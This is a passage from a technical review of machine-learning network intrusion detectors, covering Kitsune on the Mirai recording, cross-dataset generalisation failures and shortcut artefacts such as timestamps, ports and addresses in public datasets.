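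Kitsune then divides the 115 features into small groups that tend to rise and fall together, and gives each group to an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer. It can do this well only for patterns like those in its training data. Its error is

RMSE = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / n )

where x is the input, x′ is the reproduction and n is the number of features in the group. A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the others as its input, and its own RMSE is the packet's anomaly score. One simple way to set the alarm threshold is to use the highest score seen in training.

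After training, Kitsune stops learning. It scales later values of each feature by the smallest and largest values seen in training, so that the training range runs from 0 to 1. A device that is ten times as busy as any in training gets a scaled count of about 10. The autoencoder's outputs can't exceed 1, so the error is large even if the device is harmless. As with Luo's firewall, traffic from any malware already active during training becomes part of what Kitsune treats as normal.

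### Two hours on a small network

Mirsky and colleagues made most of their recordings on a video surveillance network. They made the Mirai recording on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine household devices, including a thermostat, a baby monitor and two doorbells. They infected one of the network's security cameras with real Mirai malware. The recording contains 764,137 packets over about two hours, and they trained Kitsune on the first 52 minutes.

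Jacobs and colleagues count about 120,000 packets in the 70 benign minutes and 640,000 in the 50 minutes of attack. The whole network therefore averaged about 29 packets a second before the attack and 213 during it. They put the increase at about sixfold, slightly less than the ratio of these averages.

### A rule that only counts packets

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues compared Kitsune with a boxplot rule, a standard way to find outliers. They counted the packets in a sliding ten-second window and used benign traffic to find the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which enclose the middle half of the counts. The rule labels a packet malicious if its window's count is below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

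| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Recall with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious packet scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The boxplot rule did better than Kitsune on all three measures, using one feature instead of 115.

The recording made this unusually easy. Arp and colleagues noticed that all benign activity seemed to stop when the attack began, after 74 minutes, and suspected that the recording combined separate observations. The labels may instead mark everything after that point as malicious, since Jacobs and colleagues describe the later part as a mixture of benign and attack traffic. Either way, the boxplot rule benefited, because it gives every packet in a window the same label, and any packets labelled benign during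 the attack would have counted as false alarms.

Arp and colleagues argue that results on this recording cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. They do not conclude that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks, and they do not recommend the boxplot rule for catching Mirai on real networks, where they expect an attack to be a tiny share of the traffic. For network traffic classification, *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) similarly reports that a simple baseline matched more complex models on several datasets, but the complex models did better on the CESNET datasets, which came from a real network.

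### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

The Kitsune test was one of four case studies in a wider review of machine learning in security. Arp and colleagues identified ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers, including the Kitsune paper, from the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected |
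|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | Artefacts separate the classes | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers omit simple or established alternatives | 20% |
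| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen scores hide practical problems, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore the rarity of attacks when interpreting scores | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss its limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

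These figures exclude papers where a pitfall was only partly present. Including those papers raises the figure for sampling bias to 90% and for data snooping to 73%. Every paper had three or more pitfalls, at least in part.

The 20% figure for spurious correlations is probably too low. Reviewers often could not tell whether a model relied on artefacts because the paper did not explain the model's decisions. In those cases, the reviewers gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. The 30 papers were also not a random sample, since Arp and colleagues chose ones that used machine learning prominently.

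### The packet counts behind Kitsune's scores

The boxplot result shows that packet volume is enough to find the attack, but not that Kitsune uses it. Jacobs and colleagues investigated whether it does with Trustee, their algorithm for extracting surrogate trees. They fitted a tree to Kitsune's anomaly scores for 300,000 packets, half benign and half from the attack. The scores are numbers rather than classes, so the team measured the tree's fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the scores that the tree reproduces.

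The full tree had a fidelity of 0.99, and a version pruned to two splits still reached 0.94. Both splits used the weight of the sending device, one at λ = 0.01 with a threshold of 2,700 and the other at λ = 1 with a threshold of 139. The pruned tree predicted a score of 0.018 for packets below both thresholds, 12.49 for packets above both, and 5.338 for a small third group.

As with Trustee's earlier trees, high fidelity does not show that the detector used these particular features, because many of Kitsune's 115 features depend on traffic volume and could have worked equally well.

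Jacobs and colleagues got better evidence by spreading out the attack's ARP requests, the messages a device broadcasts to find other machines on its local network, without changing the requests themselves. They made three versions of the recording, limiting traffic to 10–50, 30–70 and 50–90 packets a second, and ran Kitsune on each with the same amount of training. The scores fell with the traffic volume until they were within the benign range, which had a maximum of about 6.9 in the original recording.

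Spreading out the packets also changed the gaps between them, which Kitsune measures too, so the test does not isolate the effect of the packet counts. The change also gave some benign packets unusually high scores. Jacobs and colleagues were not sure why, but suspected that the altered traffic had affected the benign packets' statistics.

Volume is a more reasonable clue than an IP TTL, because scanning and flooding produce many packets. The artefact specific to this recording is the wide gap between a nearly idle network and a noisy attack. Jacobs and colleagues conclude only that Kitsune has a problem detecting Mirai. They write that the results do not imply it is unfit to detect other attacks if its training data are representative.

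### The thresholds as packet rates

Suppose a device sends r packets a second at regular intervals. Its weight shrinks by a factor of 2^(−λ/r) between packets and then grows by 1, so it settles at

w = 1 / (1 − 2^(−λ/r)) ≈ r / (λ ln 2)

The approximation is good when r is much larger than λ. Rearranging it gives r ≈ wλ ln 2, so the threshold of 139 at λ = 1 corresponds to about 96 packets a second. The threshold of 2,700 at λ = 0.01 corresponds to about 19 packets a second, but the device has to sustain that rate for minutes. Mirsky and colleagues call λ = 0.01 a one-minute window, although a packet still counts for 66% of its original value after a minute.

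These rates were high for the network in the Mirai recording, where 29 packets a second across 12 devices is about 2.4 each. They would be low on the surveillance network that Mirsky and colleagues used for their other recordings, where the four camera models averaged between 195 and 350 packets a second in normal use.

| Sender | Packets a second | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
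| Average device in the Mirai recording before the attack | 2.4 | 4 | 340 |
| Tree's thresholds | 96 and 19 | 139 | 2,700 |
| Least busy surveillance camera | 195 | 280 | 28,000 |
| Busiest surveillance camera | 350 | 500 | 50,000 |

An ordinary camera on this network was about as busy as the whole household network under attack. All four camera models would exceed both thresholds, so the tree would give their ordinary video traffic the same score as the Mirai attack, 12.49. Even if the published rates include packets sent to the cameras and only half the packets come from the cameras themselves, the least busy model would send about 98 packets a second, still just above the higher threshold.

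The tree only approximates Kitsune, and the approximation may be worse on another network. But Kitsune's scaling suggests the same outcome. If the largest weight in training had been 2,700, the busiest camera's weight would scale to about 19, and no autoencoder output could come close to that. Mirsky and colleagues trained Kitsune from scratch for each recording, so they did not test this kind of transfer.

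If Kitsune were trained on the surveillance network, it would treat the cameras' traffic as normal, as the developers intended, but traffic volume would become less useful for detecting an infection. An infected camera that stopped sending video and produced 213 packets a second of attack traffic could be sending less traffic than usual. Kitsune would then have to rely on other features, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. This may work, since Kitsune did well at detecting a hidden wiretap on that network, an attack that affected the timing of packets more than their number.

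### False alarms on other traffic

Another detector had a similar problem with ordinary traffic. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Digital Chain of Custody*, ran a classifier on 16 seconds of traffic from their own computer. It labelled all 111 events malicious, although they had checked by hand that the traffic was legitimate. SHAP identified one cause as a raw count of recent events, which made the classifier treat a briefly active computer like a sustained attack. They added a rate per second and corrected two other faults, and the classifier then labelled about 87% of events normal. Because they made the changes together, the effect of the count alone is unknown.

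Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, tested Kitsune with its default settings on five datasets. Its F1 score was 0.935 on the Mirai recording and 0.948 on another collection of household-device traffic, but 0.022 on CIC-IDS-2017 and 0.040 on UNSW-NB15.

Part of the F1 gap between Mirai and CIC-IDS-2017 comes from how common attacks were in each. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 91% of the Mirai test packets were malicious, compared with 0.5% for CIC-IDS-2017, and F1 falls when attacks are rare. But the same figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.1% on Mirai to 45% on CIC-IDS-2017, which the rarity of attacks cannot explain. On UNSW-NB15, Kitsune flagged about 29% of benign traffic and only 21% of malicious traffic, so flagged traffic was more likely to be benign than unflagged traffic.

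Hesford and colleagues suggest that Kitsune may have overfitted to certain kinds of data or lacked a representative sample of benign traffic. Where a dataset had no separate benign recording, they tried training on the benign traffic at its start. Their random sampling of the larger datasets may also have contributed to the failure, because removing packets lowers Kitsune's counts and lengthens the gaps it measures. They do not report which datasets they sampled, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the failure came from the networks themselves.

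## One detector explained on several networks' flow records

Kitsune computes its own statistics from packets, so researchers can run it on any packet recording. Most detectors take ready-made flow records, but the makers of public datasets each chose their own features. BoT-IoT, for example, has 42 original features and ToN-IoT has 44, and the two sets come from different recording tools. A detector trained on one dataset therefore often can't run on another. To test a detector across networks, researchers have to recompute the same features from both networks' packets or keep only the few features that both datasets share.

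### NetFlow and CICFlowMeter features

Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, compared two candidates for a common feature set: 43 features based on NetFlow, a widely used industry format for flow records, and 83 features from CICFlowMeter, the program used to build CIC-IDS-2017. They tested both on CIC-IDS-2018, which simulates an organisation's network, and on ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, which simulate networks of connected devices. After removing addresses and ports, they trained a random forest and a small neural network on each dataset with each feature set.

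| Dataset | Forest F1, NetFlow | Forest F1, CICFlowMeter | Neural network F1, NetFlow | Neural network F1, CICFlowMeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ToN-IoT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| BoT-IoT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

NetFlow did better in every comparison, although the two tools also divide traffic into flows differently. BoT-IoT has 37.8 million flows in one format and 13.4 million in the other, so the models were not tested on quite the same data.

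Sarhan and colleagues trained and tested each model within a single dataset. Their results show that 43 features contain enough information to separate the classes on each network, but not that a rule learned on one network works on another. Some of that information may be about location. Their SHAP analysis ranked features based on the IP TTL among the most influential in the NetFlow format, and nPrintML had already used the IP TTL as a shortcut.

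The SHAP values also varied widely between datasets. Each dataset had its own trained models, so the variation could come from the models, the traffic or both.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, kept each trained model fixed and changed the traffic it was tested on. They added UNSW-NB15 to the same three datasets, all in NetFlow format, and merged every attack type into one class. They trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all four, which gave four tests within a dataset and twelve across datasets per model. Of the seven models, four learned from labelled flows (a random forest, a similar method called Extra Tree, and two neural networks) and three were anomaly detectors.

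The supervised models had an average F1 of 88% when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 32% when tested on a different one. The anomaly detectors fell from 70% to 42%, and Layeghy and Portmann concluded that these detectors generalise better. But they tested the anomaly detectors on data with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows. Labelling every flow an attack would give an F1 of 67% on such data, well above the 42% that the anomaly detectors averaged on a new network.

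The same comparison changes what many of the supervised scores mean. Attacks make up 99.6% of the flows in BoT-IoT, 64% in ToN-IoT, 12% in CIC-IDS-2018 and 4% in UNSW-NB15. The table gives F1 for the simpler of the two neural networks. Its last row is calculated from the published class sizes.

| Training data | Tested on BoT-IoT | Tested on ToN-IoT | Tested on CIC-IDS-2018 | Tested on UNSW-NB15 |
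|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.8% | 85.5% | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| ToN-IoT | 0.6% | 94.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 91.8% | 69.0% | 46.3% | 0.1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 71.4% | 3.8% | 34.9% | 90.6% |
| None: label every flow an attack | 99.8% | 78.0% | 21.4% | 7.7% |

The neural network trained on BoT-IoT did about as well on that dataset as a rule that ignores its input. On each of the other three datasets, the random forest and Extra Tree trained on BoT-IoT had the same F1 as this network to two decimal places. Such different models would be unlikely to agree so closely unless they gave nearly every flow the same label or had learned the same simple rule. They may well have labelled almost every flow an attack, although that would not reproduce the scores exactly.

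Layeghy and Portmann also emphasise that transfer was asymmetric. Extra Tree had an F1 of 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% in the other direction. Much of this difference could come from the datasets' different shares of attacks. A detector that flagged 90% of flows at random would have an F1 of about 95% on BoT-IoT and 8% on UNSW-NB15.

### The same neural network with two feature rankings

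To explain the failures, Layeghy and Portmann computed SHAP values for the neural network trained on BoT-IoT, once on flows from BoT-IoT and once on flows from UNSW-NB15. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. On BoT-IoT, protocol came first, with a mean of 0.005. On UNSW-NB15, flow duration came first with 0.014, and protocol was fifth with 0.008.

They took this as a clear sign that the model behaves entirely differently on the two datasets. But the model's weights had not changed, and protocol's mean effect on the score was higher on UNSW-NB15 than on BoT-IoT. Protocol dropped to fifth only because four other features affected the score even more.

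A detector's feature ranking can change between networks just because their flows differ. By Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its weight times its average distance from the background mean. Suppose duration runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.04. If durations on one network are on average 0.1 from the background mean, duration has a value of 0.004 and ranks below a protocol feature with 0.005. If the average distance on another network is 0.35, duration's value rises to 0.014, and it ranks above the protocol feature if that feature stays at 0.005. A neural network is not linear, so the effect of duration can also depend on the other features of the flow.

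The background may have changed too. Layeghy and Portmann do not state which background sample they used. The two-feature detector showed that this choice alone can remove a feature from an explanation. Explaining both sets of flows against the same background would have ruled out a change of background as a cause of the difference. Repeating the calculation with new random samples would have shown how much of the difference was noise.

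The SHAP values were also very small. If the model's output was a probability, the ten highest-ranked features together moved the score by at most 0.05 on average on BoT-IoT and 0.14 on UNSW-NB15. If the model labelled almost everything an attack, as its F1 scores suggest, changes this small would rarely have altered a label. The two rankings may therefore describe minor variations in a score that nearly always stayed on the same side of the threshold.

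### Can a changed ranking reveal bias?

An operator can infer from a changed ranking that the new network's traffic affects the detector differently from the training traffic, but not whether the detector relies on a local artefact. Flow duration, for example, would have the same SHAP value whether it reflected how an attack works or how long the researchers left a tool running.

An unchanged SHAP ranking does not guarantee that the detector is still accurate, because SHAP does not use the correct labels. If a company's own nightly security scans replaced attacks that looked identical in the flow records, one for one, the SHAP values would stay the same, but every alarm on a scan would be false.

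Layeghy and Portmann offer some evidence that detectors with more stable explanations transfer better. Across the 16 pairs, feature importance varied more for one anomaly detector, an isolation forest, than for two one-class support-vector machines, which learn a boundary around benign traffic. The isolation forest's F1 fell by 50 points on average, while the support-vector machines' F1 fell by 17 to 18. But the two support-vector machines are versions of the same method and had almost identical scores, so this is close to comparing only two detectors.

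Plots of SHAP values for individual flows were more informative than the rankings. When Layeghy and Portmann took the Extra Tree model trained on BoT-IoT and tested it on ToN-IoT, every feature had a SHAP value of zero except the highest IP TTL in the flow. High TTLs pushed the score towards "attack" and low TTLs towards "benign". Given what TTL measures, this is a good reason to suspect the same kind of shortcut as nPrintML's, even without comparing rankings.

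This model's F1 of 85.5% on ToN-IoT does not by itself show that it had learned something general, because the same research group built both datasets and the two testbeds may share a pattern of IP TTLs. As with the domain-name classifiers tested at Siemens, a cross-network test cannot reveal an artefact that both datasets contain.

### Transfer tests from 2026

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, found a similar collapse in accuracy between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. When trained and tested on the same dataset, their random forest was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on ToN-IoT. When tested on the other dataset, its accuracy was 38.07% after training on UNSW-NB15 and 39.54% after training on ToN-IoT.

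The published precision and recall imply that the forest did worse than guessing. On ToN-IoT, it flagged about 62% of benign flows but only 38% of attacks. On UNSW-NB15, it flagged about 84% of benign flows and 53% of attacks. Uninformative rules would have flagged both classes at about the same rate, so some patterns that indicated an attack on one network must have indicated benign traffic on the other.

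Logistic regression reached 77.79% accuracy on ToN-IoT by flagging nearly every flow in a test set where about 78% were attacks, so the score is not good evidence that it transferred better than the random forest. The size of the random forest's drop is also uncertain, because Hossain and colleagues used each dataset's full feature set for within-dataset tests but only seven shared features for cross-dataset tests. They do not report the forest's within-dataset results with those seven.

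In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) tested whether SHAP could help choose features that transfer between datasets. They trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and tested on CIC-IDS-2018, with eight classes of traffic. A random forest had an accuracy of about 83%, but its macro-F1 was 0.127. Labelling everything benign would have produced about the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.11.

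Kılıç and Şengül found the same top 20 SHAP features for the forest whether they used 400 flows or 10,000. Both samples came from CIC-IDS-2017, so this shows only that sampling noise was low. Training the forest on those 20 features raised its macro-F1 on the 2018 data to 0.166, and removing the port features among them raised it further, to 0.208. SHAP had ranked the ports highly because they were useful on the training network. XGBoost did not benefit from using fewer features.

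Some port numbers were missing from the 2018 data, and Kılıç and Şengül had filled the gaps with zeros. Removing the port features therefore removed a faulty input as well as a possible shortcut, and either change could explain the improvement.

### Small models for industrial networks

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* reports on detectors small enough to run on industrial equipment with little memory. The researchers trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from a testbed of connected devices. They then tested the models on Gotham, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

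The three datasets had no raw feature in common, so the researchers built 16 yes-or-no features from TCP flags, protocols and ports. To prevent models from memorising port numbers, they sorted ports into four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151.

| Test data | Share of attacks | F1 of the four models | F1 if every flow is labelled an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | About 50% | 0.971–0.972 | 0.67 |
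| Gotham | 10.6% | 0.180–0.275 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 7.3% | 0.093–0.134 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL-IIoT, none of the models did better than labeling every flow an attack. The decision tree caught 98% of attacks but also flagged about 99% of benign flows. WUSTL-IIoT has no TCP flags, so the researchers set all four flag features to zero. Some of the failure may therefore come from this conversion rather than from the network.

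The researchers also report that WUSTL-IIoT looked easier than Gotham with balanced classes and harder with the natural mix. They conclude that the evaluation method can reverse which network seems harder. But their published scores imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL-IIoT sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. F1 rises with the share of attacks, so this difference probably explains most of the reversal.

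The researchers computed SHAP values only on Edge-IIoTset, where port categories accounted for 83% of total importance in the decision tree. They then counted how often the tree's top feature, a missing destination port, occurred in each network's attacks, which is better evidence about the cause of the failure than a comparison of rankings. It was present in 40.5% of attack records in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT. A detector that treats a missing port as a sign of attack would therefore rarely find that sign in attacks on the other networks.

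The missing ports are probably an artefact of data recording or processing. If half the records are attacks, about 20% of all records are attacks without a destination port. But only 11.5% of the traffic used ICMP, a protocol without ports, and nearly all the rest used TCP, which always has them. Many of these records must therefore come from TCP packets whose port number was lost.

Labelled data from the new network helped some models. After the researchers retrained the decision tree with 14,805 additional examples from Gotham, its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. One of the neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data they tried.

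### Different attacks as well as different networks

One objection to all these tests is that the datasets differ in more than their networks. ToN-IoT includes ransomware and password attacks, while BoT-IoT consists almost entirely of flooding and scanning. A detector may therefore fail on a second dataset because the attacks are new to it, even if it learned nothing specific to its training network.

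Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, addressed part of this objection. They tested four kinds of classifier on CIC-IDS-2017 and CIC-IDS-2018, using the original versions and versions with recomputed features. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100% for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones. A classifier cannot raise its MCC by labelling every flow as an attack. The average MCC was 94.6% when classifiers were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 29.4% when they were tested on a different one. The second figure drops to 27.4% after correcting an average that had counted a negative score as positive.

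They then trained each detector to recognise one attack and tested it on the attack with the same name in the other dataset. For seven of the twelve attacks, 40 of 112 combinations of classifier and datasets had an MCC above 50%. For the other five, none did, although some of those attacks had too few examples to learn from even within one dataset. Because detectors often failed even on attacks with the same name, new types of attack cannot explain the whole collapse in performance.

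However, attacks with the same name often differed between recordings. In the 2018 recording of one flooding attack, the average packet length was exactly 140.571429 bytes in every flow, while in the 2017 recording it fell into three clusters. For another attack, the 2018 data had 105,550 flows but only 56 distinct records. A detector could memorise such an attack and still miss it if someone changed the attack tool's settings, even on the same network.

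Slowloris, which ties up a web server with slow requests, was the only attack with similar feature values in both datasets. In tests using two features, performance on Slowloris fell by 39% on average between datasets, compared with 84% for the other attacks. This suggests that differences in how the researchers ran the attacks caused much of the fall. The smaller fall for Slowloris could come from the network, the benign traffic or smaller differences in the attack.

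Near-copies may also have inflated the scores within datasets. Campos could not hold out whole attack campaigns in the NetFlow versions of these datasets because those versions combine all flows in one file without preserving time boundaries. Layeghy and Portmann's results therefore cannot show how much of the average 56-point fall in F1 came from near-copies.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the network by running the same attack tools with the same settings on two networks and recording both with the same software. They could then test a detector on every combination of benign traffic and attacks from the two, keeping the share of attacks constant. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried something similar with existing datasets. They kept the benign traffic from one dataset and added attacks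 from others, and detection fell sharply even though the benign traffic had not changed. But the added attacks also contained traces of the networks they were recorded on, so the test could not fully separate the effect of a new attack from that of a new network.

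## Addresses, clocks and recording sessions in IoT and botnet data

Researchers can check for a specific artefact within one dataset by removing the features that carry it, retraining the detector and comparing the scores. Tests on a second dataset rarely show which artefact made a detector fail. Addresses, timestamps and recording sessions are obvious artefacts to check. Whoever stages a dataset decides which machines attack and when, so any of the three can almost determine the label.

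### Start time and source port in CTU-13

The survey by Nadeem and colleagues includes a tutorial on finding such features. It uses CTU-13, a set of thirteen recordings from a Czech university in 2011. In each recording, the university's researchers ran one malware sample and mixed its traffic with normal and background traffic, according to Stratosphere IPS's *The CTU-13 Dataset*.

Nadeem and colleagues trained a boosted tree ensemble on 12 flow features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious flows and on benign ones, was 86.4%. SHAP values for 140 flows showed that it relied strongly on destination port, source port and start time. They also fitted a nine-node decision tree to the labels, so it is not a surrogate for the ensemble. This tree reached 83.6% using start time and source port.

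In a more direct test, Nadeem and colleagues changed only the start time of one benign flow, which the ensemble had given a 65% probability of being malicious. After they moved the start time four weeks earlier, the ensemble gave the flow a 94% probability of being benign.

In the ninth recording, *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-50*, the time alone was enough to tell clean traffic from infected traffic on the ten virtual machines. According to the log, the researchers started the machines from 12:27 on 17 August 2011 and recorded their normal behaviour for nearly two hours. They infected the first at 14:24 and the last at 15:04, and shut them all down just after 17:00.

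A decision tree that relies on start time can't work on later traffic. The dataset stores start time as the number of seconds since 1970, so every new flow has a higher value than any flow in training. Because the tree compares that value with fixed thresholds, it sends all new flows down the same branch as the latest training flows. Start time then pushes every new flow towards the same label, whatever the flow contains.

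Source port also fails, because it depends on the operating system, which picks the number when a program opens a connection. The infected machines ran Windows XP, which by default picks a number from 1025 to 5000. *ENCODE* (2022) found that the three most common source ports in the malicious flows were 2077, 1025 and 2079. A model that uses them has learned to recognise the virtual machines, much as Cisco's detector learned Windows XP's ciphersuite list. It would flag a clean XP machine and could miss the same botnet on a system with another port range.

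Without start time and source port, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% for the ensemble and 58.1% for the tree, where guessing would give 50%. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement because the two features had only made the models look accurate. The fall shows how much of the score depended on those features, but the test flows still came from CTU-13, so it doesn't show that the new models would do better on other data.

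The remaining 74.4% may also depend on an artefact, because the ensemble still used destination port as a feature. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained random forests on one feature at a time. On CTU-13 with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, destination port alone gave 70.6% accuracy. It worked best on recordings where the botnet scanned many ports while ordinary users kept to a few.

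Destination port caused at least one error in the tutorial. The ensemble missed a botnet flow to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote control, because most training flows to that port were labelled benign. Some of those flows may have been attacks. According to the log of the ninth recording, outsiders made many attempts to break in through port 3389. The log also contains a warning not to treat flows from unknown computers to the infected machines as malicious in themselves.

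These problems are common in staged datasets. D'hooge and colleagues examined ten and found that source addresses often separated the classes perfectly, and source ports gave accuracies from 60% to over 90%. Timestamps alone gave about 70% on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets that had them. D'hooge and colleagues add that deleting the address columns is not enough if researchers have already used them to compute other features, such as totals per sender.

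An anomaly detector can use addresses too. *NetVAD* (2026) points out that the attackers' addresses in CIC-IDS2017 appear only in the test data, so a detector could flag them just for being new.

### A dataset labelled by address and clock

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, removed features more systematically. They used CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset from a laboratory network of small computers that imitate Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as connected sensors. Of its 3,617,388 flows, 849,395 come from a separate benign set and the rest from 126 recordings. About a fifth of the flows are attacks.

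Outside the spoofing class, one machine sent 99.50% of the attack flows. The dataset's makers also recorded the benign traffic first, then each kind of attack in its own period.

In *Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection*, Martínez, Cambra and colleagues (2026) labelled a flow as an attack if it overlapped a scheduled attack and had the attacker's address at one end. For spoofing, where the attacker secretly relays traffic between other machines, they used the schedule alone. A model with both addresses and timestamps could therefore reproduce the labelling rule without learning anything about attacks.

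### Four feature sets

Roy and Minu trained LightGBM (a boosted ensemble of trees), a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, each on four sets of features. The full set had 75 features: six host identifiers, two ports, 12 application and protocol fields, and 55 measurements of behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing. They added timestamps only to the behaviour set, not to the full set.

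They put about 80% of each attack's recordings in the training set and the rest in the test set, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the two classes, benign and attack.

| Model | All 75 features | Without host identifiers | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36% | 88.07% | 92.58% | 99.28% |
| Random forest | 89.11% | 89.09% | 92.59% | 97.37% |
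| Neural network | 88.66% | 88.65% | 92.55% | 84.07% |
| Linear model | 89.86% | 89.33% | 90.62% | 90.62% |

Roy and Minu conclude that models generalise better when they use behaviour alone, because ports and protocol fields make them overfit to the testbed. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. LightGBM gained 4.2 points from using behaviour alone, but its scores in that setting had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the three seeds.

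The gain could still be real. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network all had the same standard deviation, 8.18 points, which suggests that the score depended mainly on which recordings were in the test set. Comparing the feature sets seed by seed would remove most of that variation, but Roy and Minu report only averages.

### Why trees can use a timetable

Timestamps had a clearer effect, raising LightGBM's score by 6.7 points and lowering its standard deviation to 0.4. Keeping recordings apart did not prevent this, because the held-out recordings of an attack came from the same period as the training ones.

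Suppose attacks happen on Tuesday and Thursday, and all traffic on Monday and Wednesday is benign. A tree can split on time more than once, so it can isolate Tuesday and Thursday and then apply other rules within each day. Roy and Minu write the score of a tree ensemble as a sum of terms of the form

wₖ × 1[startₖ ≤ t ≤ endₖ] × 1[the flow meets the other conditions of branch k]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Each branch can have its own time window and its own weight wₖ.

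A linear model with the score w·x + vt + b has a single weight v for the time t. If v is positive, the term vt rises steadily through the week, so it can raise Thursday's score relative to Wednesday's only by also raising Wednesday's relative to Tuesday's. Therefore, no value of v picks out both attack days.

This explains why the linear model could not isolate each attack, but not why it gained nothing from the timestamps. The separate benign traffic came first, so treating later flows as more suspicious should have helped somewhat. Perhaps the behaviour features had already identified that traffic. The timestamps' weights averaged 0.26 in magnitude, compared with up to 5.92 for behaviour features.

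Not every flexible model benefits, either. The neural network could in principle have learned the time windows, but its average recall for denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.9% to 72.5%. A single failed run probably caused most of the drop, since the average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 18%.

### Which attacks the detector caught

| Attack | Attack flows | LightGBM's recall, behaviour alone |
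|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 593,576 | 99.94% |
| Spoofing | 61,042 | 35.66% |
| Network scanning | 51,155 | 99.92% |
| Database attacks (SQL injection) | 33,814 | 99.97% |
| DNS beaconing | 1,611 | 0% |
| Message injection | 486 | 88.56% |
| Password guessing | 223 | 92.75% |

Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall for spoofing from 35.66% to 99.50%. Roy and Minu attribute the low recall without timestamps to the similarity between relayed and normal traffic. It could also result from how Martínez and colleagues labelled spoofing. They used time alone, so a harmless exchange between two devices during a spoofing session counts as an attack. A detector can identify such a flow from its timestamp but not from its behaviour.

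DNS beaconing imitates malware that contacts its controller through DNS lookups at regular intervals. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78% of it on average with all 75 features, but none of it with behavioural features alone. Each flow contains an ordinary small query, and the regular timing that would reveal the malware appears only across many flows. Roy and Minu suggest combining flows over time but did not test this.

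Roy and Minu attribute the original 27.78% beaconing recall to memorising the attacker's address. That seems doubtful, because Martínez and colleagues confirmed that every attack flow outside the spoofing class had this address at one end, so a model that had memorised it should have caught nearly all the beaconing. The behaviour-only feature set also left out ports and application fields, and Roy and Minu do not report beaconing recall with only the host identifiers removed, so any of these features could have produced the 27.78%.

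### Keeping recordings apart

To measure leakage between recordings, Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM with a random split, which puts flows from the same recording in both the training and test sets.

| Features | Recall, recordings apart | Recall, random split | Macro-F1, recordings apart | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
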